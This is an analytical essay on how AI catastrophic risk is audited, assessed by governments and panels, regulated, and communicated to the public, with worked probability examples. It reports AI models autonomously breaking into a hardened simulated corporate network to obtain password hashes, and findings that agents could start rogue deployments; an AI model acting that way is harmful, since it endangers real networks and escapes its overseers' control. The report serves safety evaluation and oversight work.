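"Independently reviewed" can mean that one person spent a week reading a document or that a team spent months in the company's offices. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish such reviews in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a company's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to private information. They argue that publishing more information will never be enough by itself, because some of the details are legitimately confidential and take experts to interpret.

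Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The best existing reviews are roughly at this level. At the second, auditors have more access, do more to check the company's statements, and examine the organisation as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company were trying to deceive them. Countries might be able to rely on such audits in a treaty, but nobody yet knows how to do everything they would require.

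By these definitions, the pilot review belongs at the first level. The November assessment had some features of the second, including months of access and data that METR analysed itself, but METR could not check most of that data against any source outside the company. Printing the level on the cover of a review would help readers see how thorough it was. The level is separate from the findings, and an audit at the highest level could conclude that a model is extremely dangerous, so a company could falsely present a high level of assurance as a low level of risk.

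The levels also only partly solve the problem of redaction. If an auditor publishes only a one-sentence conclusion, readers have to trust the auditor completely, even if the audit itself was perfect. People accept this from financial auditors, who work to common standards and can lose their licence or face lawsuits if they are careless. So far, AI auditors have very little in the way of common standards or penalties for carelessness. Governments would have to decide whether to require audits by law.

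### Whether safety frameworks promise too much

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, objects to the policies on which all these documents rest. Under a typical policy, a company keeps building more capable models until a test shows a dangerous ability, and then has to add safeguards or stop. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which the institute's researchers published in 2025, argues that this makes sense only if the company is confident that it will recognise the danger in time and know what to do about it. The institute thinks nobody understands AI well enough to have that confidence.

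A rough calculation shows which part of the plan matters most. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of noticing a dangerous ability in time. If it does notice, it has a 90% chance of having good enough safeguards ready, and if it doesn't have them, a 90% chance of actually stopping. The chance that the plan works is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

Nearly all of the 11% chance of failure comes from the company failing to notice danger. Better safeguards and more willingness to stop would hardly lower that chance, so a framework is about as reliable as the company's ability to detect danger.

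Anthropic's record on detection partly supports the institute's criticism. By February 2026, most of the company's tests of automated research were no longer informative, and it relied instead on a survey whose lowest answer was "less than 50%". In August it reported that it had not reached a twofold speed-up, but METR later thought that it plausibly had. Both mistakes erred toward reassurance, though neither did any known harm.

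Companies can answer that a framework doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having, and that without a threshold METR would have had nothing to check. An early warning threshold should also come well before the danger. Anthropic may have crossed the threshold without noticing at first, but METR still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. This is a good reply if the gap between the warning and the danger is large, but neither Anthropic nor METR has published an estimate of that gap.

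The gap also shrinks as progress accelerates. Anthropic's August report applied to 15 July, and 118 days after that date the company announced that it had met the threshold. If its models were improving twice as fast as before, they improved as much in those 118 days as they previously would have in nearly eight months.

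## Assessments by governments and international panels

Public bodies can assess AI without taking money from companies, although most still need companies for access to models. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel review published research. National risk registers score many kinds of disaster on one scale, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself. None of them has published a probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe.

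### The International AI Safety Report

Governments called for a shared scientific assessment of AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Britain commissioned the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second report, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to a panel of government-nominated experts, senior advisers, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

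The writers had full discretion over the text, and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. However, the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, supplies the secretariat together with Bengio's institute in Quebec. The British minister for AI predicts in a foreword that the effort "will build trust, enable adoption". A minister who wants people to adopt AI has some reason to prefer a reassuring report, though nothing suggests that this influenced the writers. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues list as nominating a panel member.

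The British government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the report's rules on disagreement. The writers should try to reach a consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and they may record dissenting views. They explain the disagreement about jobs well, setting out why some economists expect new work to replace the old and others expect lower wages and employment.

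The 2026 edition states without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control. In the following weeks, METR found that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. This does not contradict the Safety Report, which counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. But someone who read only the Safety Report would have been less worried than someone who read both.

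The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI's abilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This range is so wide that the claim is almost certain to be correct, but a minister planning for 2030 needs to know whether the chance of dramatic acceleration is 5% or 50%.

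### The UN panel and the price of consensus

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. According to the United Nations Information Center, the panel will report every year and also plans shorter briefs on single topics.

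The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* came out in July 2026. The panel has a mandate to record disagreements as well as consensus. The report represents "a broad consensus", and members do not have to endorse every detail. It warns that the gap between AI's growing abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

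Panel members with very different estimates can all agree that AI "may" cause a catastrophe. Suppose five members put the chance at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. All five could sign that statement, and readers would not learn that the highest estimate is 4,000 times the lowest. The panel could instead publish the five estimates without names, which would not require the members to agree.

A search for consensus can hide the worst outcomes, as it did at the IPCC. The panel's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out possible faster flow of ice sheets into the sea, because scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed another consensus. The argument is stronger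 for AI, where Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus to report.

The UN panel and the Safety Report are also not independent of each other. Bengio leads both, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report.

### Scoring disasters on a grid

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret assessment. The 2023 edition scores each danger from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The lowest likelihood score means a chance below 0.2%, and the highest means above 25%. The chance is measured over five years for accidents and natural disasters, and over two years for deliberate attacks. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event. The pandemic scenario has up to 840,000 deaths in Britain and a likelihood of 5–25%.

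The grid makes it easy to compare floods, pandemics and power cuts, and it forces officials to choose a range of probabilities. It works badly for the most extreme dangers, because its outermost categories have no outer limit. The top impact score begins at about 1,000 deaths. Here are two disasters that would share a square on the grid, each with a 0.1% chance of happening:

0.001 × 1,500 deaths = 1.5 expected deaths

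0.001 × 69,000,000 deaths = 69,000 expected deaths

The second disaster kills everyone in Britain, and its expected toll is 46,000 times higher. The lowest likelihood score is just as broad, since it would cover both a 1 in 600 chance of catastrophe and the 1 in 50 million bound from the Brookhaven supernova argument. Adding a few more levels at both ends would solve this.

The register does not score "chronic" risks, meaning continuing problems that make other dangers worse. The 2023 edition discusses AI as one of these, so AI has no score of its own. That is reasonable for misinformation, but a loss of control over AI would be an event, and officials could write a scenario for it and score it like any other.

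### What Congress asked for and what it got

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The assessment had to include expert estimates of how likely such events were over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for each risk where feasible and credible. RAND, a research organisation, did the work through a centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security.

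The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. It concludes that the risk from the last four has been rising or will probably rise in the coming decade. It gives probabilities for natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, which have left a geological record, but none for an AI catastrophe.

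Leaving out an estimate for AI was defensible, since the law recognized that some estimates might not be credible. But without one, Congress could not compare AI with the other five dangers, which was a large part of the reason for assessing them together. Given a wide range, such as 0.1% to 10%, and the reasons for it, members of Congress would have known that AI might be far more or far less dangerous than a supervolcano.

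### A network that nobody was defending

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 within Britain's technology department, studied more than 30 leading AI systems in about its first two years. On 1 December 2026 it announced, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

The Zero Energy network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with a security firm and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak route planted for the models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the password that controls the research department's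 Windows machines. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

If each attempt has the same chance of success, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply that the chance is at least 78%, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). But all 12 attempts were on one network, Zero Energy. The sample size is therefore one for estimating the share of similar networks that the model could break into, and the same formula gives a lower bound of only 5%. Breaking into two or three different networks built for the test would raise that bound, but 100 more successes on Zero Energy would not.

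The institute was open about the other limits of the test, and they affect the result in different directions:

| Condition of the test | Effect |
|---|---|
| No security team was watching | Easier than a well-staffed company |
| An error in a router let the models reach internal services | Easier than the institute intended |
| One Windows protection for passwords was off | Easier than a network that uses it |
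| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Shows what the model can do, but not what the public can get it to do |
| The models had limited budgets and no human helper | May understate their ability |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Fewer ways in, but less to search through |

The absence of defenders matters most when judging the danger to real companies. A median of 15.4 hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice an intruder and disconnect the machines. The test therefore shows that the models can find a route to the password, but not that they could follow it before somebody stopped them.

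Because of the router error, the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect started as an attacker who already has a foothold. That is still a realistic danger, since criminals often get a foothold by tricking an employee, but the test does not show that the models could break in from outside. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

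Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for measuring ability, because thieves who stole the model could remove them and skilled users might get around them. To estimate the danger from public use, one also needs to know how well they work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

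1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The real figure could be much lower, because some requests may fail every time, OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts, and an attacker would need help with many steps in a row. The institute's result did not cover the safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the figure is lower.

The institute wants people to read its result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of what the models can do on this network, since more money or better tools could only help. But the danger could be lower for a company that has its own security team and working safeguards between it and the model.

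### Checking OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI had given both models its highest rating for cyber danger, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this rating if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack "end-to-end" against a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results support the rating under the second criterion.

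The support is good but incomplete, because an end-to-end attack includes getting in, and the router error made that step easier. One can reply that real routers have errors too, and that the models noticed this one and used it. There is less evidence for the first ground. Irregular, a private evaluator, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. The rating still stands, because OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two grounds.

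The Zero Energy test was an unusual check because OpenAI had already rated its own model as dangerous. A company gains little by exaggerating its model's danger, so outside agreement adds less than it would for a rating of "low". The test did not examine OpenAI's reassuring claim that it could release such a model safely with tighter safeguards.

The timing also limited its use. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety document on 17 November, and the public saw the institute's results two weeks later. OpenAI could have changed its plans because of the test, but outsiders could not use the results to argue about the release beforehand.

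### Access and political pressure

A state institute can work with intelligence agencies, handle secret information and test models before public release. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a state institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Private auditors also get some of this access, but they cannot ask a national security agency to review their test network.

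The institute also answers to a minister whose department promotes the AI industry. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. Four months later, the US commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both cases show that a new political priority can change which questions a state body asks, though neither proves that officials altered any finding.

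Publishing an alarming result about a leading company's newest model is some evidence that the British institute is candid. It is not a hard test of candor, though, because a security institute seems more important when AI looks dangerous. A harder test would be publishing a finding that embarrassed the government, such as that a model ministers had already bought for the health service was unsafe.

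### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

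The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Otherwise, the company chooses the evaluators and arranges the payment. The full report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint its own experts to do so, so it doesn't have to rely on the evaluators the company chose.

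California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part, though the law does not require any outside involvement. They must send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. A company may redact what it publishes, but it must describe the redactions, justify them as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

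New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess the industry and publish annual reports on it.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The news site Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would then no longer choose their own assessors, as they can under California's law and the EU's code.

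| Rules | Outside assessment | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Expected, with exceptions | The company, though the Commission can also appoint experts under the Act |
| California | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it happened | The company |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Required | The government |

Government evaluators do not need a company to invite them back, but they may be reluctant to contradict a minister. As a compromise, companies could pay into a common fund and the regulator could assign the evaluators, so that no company directly pays the people who judge it.

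### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

Committees work slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The 2022 American law requires a new assessment of catastrophic risks only every ten years. The 2026 Safety Report covers research published before December 2025, so if the next edition appears in February 2027, readers will by then be relying on evidence at least 14 months old.

How much that matters depends on how fast AI is changing. The AI Security Institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete, using the time that human experts would need. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then did better than even the second estimate implied. Over 14 months, the two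 rates give:

2^(14/8) ≈ 3.4

2^(14/4.7) ≈ 7.9

So the tasks that AI can complete would be three to eight times as long by the time the next edition came out.

Tests can also become too easy soon after they are built. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's previous test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute had estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the network's 32 steps. The next network, Zero Energy, took five months to build, slightly longer than the estimated doubling time. The institute had expected it to remain difficult for much longer, but the first Astra models to try it succeeded every time.

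International bodies have started publishing more often. The International AI Safety Report had two short updates between its first and second editions, the later being the *Second key update* (2025), and the UN panel plans to revise its report during the year. Publishing more often leaves less time for review. A panel could reduce this problem by reserving its careful yearly report for methods and disagreements, which change slowly, and linking to a public table of test results that the testers update themselves.

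### One body or several

The best argument for a standing body is that it can repeat the same measurements over time. The AI Security Institute had used comparable tests for more than a year, which is how it noticed that progress had sped up. RAND's team wrote one report and had no duty to follow the subject afterwards. A permanent staff also learns where earlier assessments went wrong, and companies may find it easier to share secrets with one trusted office than with five. Most countries, however, could not run such an office. The UN panel notes that many countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

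A single assessment body can be wrong for years without anybody noticing. Two institutes that test the same model separately would expose a setup error like the one in Zero Energy, or at least show how much it mattered. They would also be harder to silence, because a minister can rename or redirect only one of them. Astronomers already have three such centres for asteroid risk.

Competition can also make things worse if companies can choose whose verdict counts. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the company needs approval from all three, the chance that the model gets through is:

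0.1³ = 0.1%

If approval from any one of them is enough, it is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

With a single assessor, the chance would have been 10%. Several assessors are therefore safer than one only if the company must submit its model to all of them and cannot hide the worst result.

There are also too few specialists to staff many full-sized institutes, as Bengio's two chairmanships suggest, and each additional body that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target. Two or three well-funded national institutes would probably be enough. They could test the same models, and an international panel could then explain to the other governments why the results differ.

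## Experiments on how the public receives uncertain warnings

An accurate assessment can still mislead people if they take "low" to mean zero, or if they distrust whoever published it. Officials and scientists also worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Psychologists have tested whether it does in two sets of experiments with more than 18,000 people.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the communicator, from trust, which the audience decides to give. Suppose readers rate both a sound report and a careless one 6 out of 7 for trust when the reports leave out their uncertainty, but rate them 5 and 3 when the reports include it. Including it lowers trust in both reports but is still better, because readers now trust the sound one more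 than the careless one. Neither set of experiments compared sound reports with careless ones, so they can show how much trust a report loses by stating its uncertainty, but not whether stating it helps people judge which reports deserve trust.

### Ranges and vague hedges

For their first experiment, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, asked 1,122 people to read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number. Others also saw either a range or a sentence admitting that the number was uncertain. The table gives the unemployment wording, with average trust on a seven-point scale across all three topics:

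| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,484,000 unemployed | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The same, with "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The same, with "it could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the vague sentence made a statistically significant difference. Over four experiments with 4,249 people, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 and 0.21 respectively. If trust follows a bell curve, then about 65% of the time a random reader of the plain number will trust it more than a random reader of the vague sentence does. For the range, the figure is 54%, and 50% would mean no effect.

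Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because people who thought it was exact have learned that it isn't. Institutions mostly fear that the public will trust them less, but giving a range had practically no effect on trust in the institution.

The exact format used to express uncertainty affects trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust in the figure, but giving the range without the 116,000 did, and so did writing "±99,000". Adding the word "estimated" did not significantly lower trust either, but it did not lead people to think the figure was uncertain.

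In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Few readers can tell whether a range of 142,000 is wide for unemployment figures. An institution with a very uncertain estimate therefore has to tell readers that the range is wide.

Van der Bles and her team also tested a real article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Readers who saw the unemployment rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it slightly less certain than those who saw no range, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much.

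Kerr and colleagues repeated the test in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague sentence instead lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source, while the vague sentence lowered that trust by 0.12.

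A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to AI because half of them read a forecast. It predicted 591 deaths a day for the following week, and adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly lower trust in the number or the source. But Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which a range around forecast COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. In their own studies, admitting uncertainty never increased trust.

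These findings may not hold in a real emergency. Most participants read short texts in an online survey and had no decision to make, and even those surveyed during the pandemic did not have to act on the number they saw. The ranges were also much narrower than those for AI. The widest range above spans a factor of 13, whereas Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic spans a factor of almost 90. Finally, the experiments covered uncertainty about a number, while much of the doubt about an AI risk rating concerns the quality of the tests and arguments behind it.

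### How people interpret "very unlikely"

The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what such phrases meant to them. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the answers often differed from the IPCC's definitions, and showing people the table of definitions helped only slightly. The meanings people gave to different phrases overlapped heavily, and some people put the phrases in the wrong order. People also gave numbers that were too high for the low-probability phrases and too low for the high-probability ones.

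If the same happens with company ratings, "very low" may alarm people more than the company intends. A company might mean 1 in 10,000 while a reader imagines 1 in 20, which is 500 times as high.

Specialists also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less. One thought an avalanche was "likely" if 8 slopes out of 100 would avalanche. This makes some sense, because an 8% chance of being buried is very high for a day's skiing. But members of the public gave answers from below 10% to 100%, so a skier could easily misunderstand the warning.

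"Low" is ambiguous for AI in the same way. A 1% chance is low for rain but very high for a global catastrophe, and a company that calls its risk "low" rarely explains what it is comparing the risk to. *Verbal probabilities* notes that people interpret such words differently depending on how severe the outcome is.

To avoid false precision, organisations often prefer words to numbers, and some try to clarify the words with official scales that give each one a range of probabilities. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales of the IPCC, NATO and the European Food Safety Authority, which define "likely" as 66–100%, 60–90% and 66–90% respectively. But for catastrophes, the IPCC's scale has the same problem as Britain's risk register, because its lowest category covers everything from 0 to 1%.

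### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A calibrated institution that issues ten separate warnings of a 1% risk will probably see nothing happen after any of them:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

If people treat a warning as a false alarm, they may ignore the next one. Much of the experimental evidence on this comes from studies of driving. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested alerts that tell drivers to make way. Drivers who had received at least one false alarm moved over more slowly when the next real alert came than drivers who had received only true alarms, but two false alarms slowed them no more than one did.

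According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, some simulator studies found that frequent false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, while others found similar responses regardless of the false alarm rate. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

The driving studies give little idea of how large the effect would be for AI. A driver learns within seconds that an alarm was false, and moving over takes almost no effort, whereas a warning about AI may concern the next 50 years, and acting on it could cost billions. The studies do suggest that the effect could start with the first false alarm.

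Volcano warnings are a closer comparison. In 1976, the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people from around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe, and the large eruption they feared never came. In 1985, an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia killed more than 20,000 people who had not been evacuated. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later assessments judged the Guadeloupe evacuation justified, whereas the failure to evacuate in Colombia brought lasting criticism. It argues that people lose confidence fastest when they take each alert as a prediction of an eruption, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. Astronomers did this with asteroid 2024 YR4 by publishing its chance of impact as a percentage.

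### False reassurance at L'Aquila

In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes worried the people of L'Aquila in central Italy. A local technician added to the alarm by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, Italy's civil protection agency brought scientific advisers to the city. In a phone call that investigators recorded, the head of the agency described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

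The scientists considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. However, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview recorded before the meeting that there was no danger and that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. When the reporter suggested that everyone could relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed.

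His explanation was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so small tremors do very little to prevent it. A cluster of them makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely. On 6 April, at 3:32 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 308 people.

In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution had accused them of assessing the risk badly and giving false reassurance, not of failing to predict an earthquake, as many foreign reports claimed. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

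Relatives testified that their families used to go outside after strong tremors but stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them. This is strong evidence that the reassurance affected some people, but nobody can know how many would have survived without it. The case also doesn't show that officials should have evacuated the city. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake that week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official who announced "no danger" each time would seem right 999 times out of 1,000 and would have little reason to stop. A better announcement would have been that a large earthquake was still improbable but much more likely than usual, and that people in old stone houses might want to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor.

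### Extinction warnings and present harms

The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticised assumed that talk of an AI doomsday distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated various harms and benefits of AI.

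The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in the two experiments that measured this. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and chance would make about three look significant at the 5% level. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, and the published *p*-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A general fall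 of 0.42 therefore seems unlikely. The paper's title is still a little more definite than its results.

The experiments cannot show whether extinction warnings distract institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but parliaments and funders have limited time and money to divide between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that attention to present harms had held steady or grown while people debated extinction. That counts against the distraction argument, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without the debate.

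### Concern without urgency

In June 2026, 52% of US adults said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but more than nine in ten of that group did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all respondents did. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can worry about extinction and still put the cost of living and healthcare first. "Likely" may also mean very different things to different respondents.

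Warning people about extinction also seems to be a poor way to get them to act. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found existential risk the weakest theme when they tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for advocacy groups, which want messages that mobilise people.

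Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people in American focus groups that summer considered catastrophe plausible only after hearing about a real incident. An institution can use this finding honestly, since a documented incident is evidence as well as a vivid example. But it should not choose its wording by what moves people most. Unlike a campaign, which succeeds if people sign a petition, a risk rating succeeds if it gives people an accurate idea of the risk, even if that makes them less worried.

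### Whom people trust about AI

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a representative sample of US adults to rate scientists on a five-point scale. AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in 2025, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in ratings for competence was less than half as large, at 3.65 against 3.91. People seem to doubt AI scientists' motives more than their skill, so a company may gain more from letting outsiders check its claims than from displaying its expertise. Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the full set of questions, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general.

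Companies and governments also struggle to win public trust on AI. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to the Bentley University and Gallup poll in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In Britain, 84% of people worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety, according to the forum post.

These surveys measure general attitudes, and people may respond differently to a particular warning. They may believe a company that calls its own product dangerous, or suspect it of advertising the product's power. Researchers could test this by showing the same rating to randomly assigned groups and telling each group that it came from a different source, such as a company, a government institute or an outside reviewer. In an experiment on news about AI's environmental effects, it made little difference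 whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

### Wording a rating

A rating for an imaginary AI model might read like this:

> The risk is very low, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance that this model causes an accident that kills more than 50 people in the next 12 months. The chance could plausibly be as high as 1 in 500 or as low as 1 in 500,000. Our biggest doubt is whether our tests revealed everything the model can do.

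The number is next to the words because readers make little use of a separate table of definitions. The range comes with a central figure and a note on how wide it is. The last sentence describes the quality of the evidence. The experiments on ranges did not cover this, so nobody knows how much it would reduce trust. It should stay in anyway, because readers who don't know about the doubts over the evidence will trust the rating more than they should.

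If the rating later rises, the announcement should explain what changed and who needs to act, as the Torino scale now does for asteroids. It should also state the probability that nothing will happen, so that people don't take a year without a catastrophe as proof that the warning was wrong.

An institution could test two versions of a rating on the public before publishing either. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.15 standard deviations that a range took off trust in a number requires this many readers for each version:

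16 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 711

The test should ask people what probability they think the rating describes and whether they trust it. Some of them should also see a rating based on seriously flawed evidence. If they trust it as much as the sound one, the wording needs more work, even if the scores are high.
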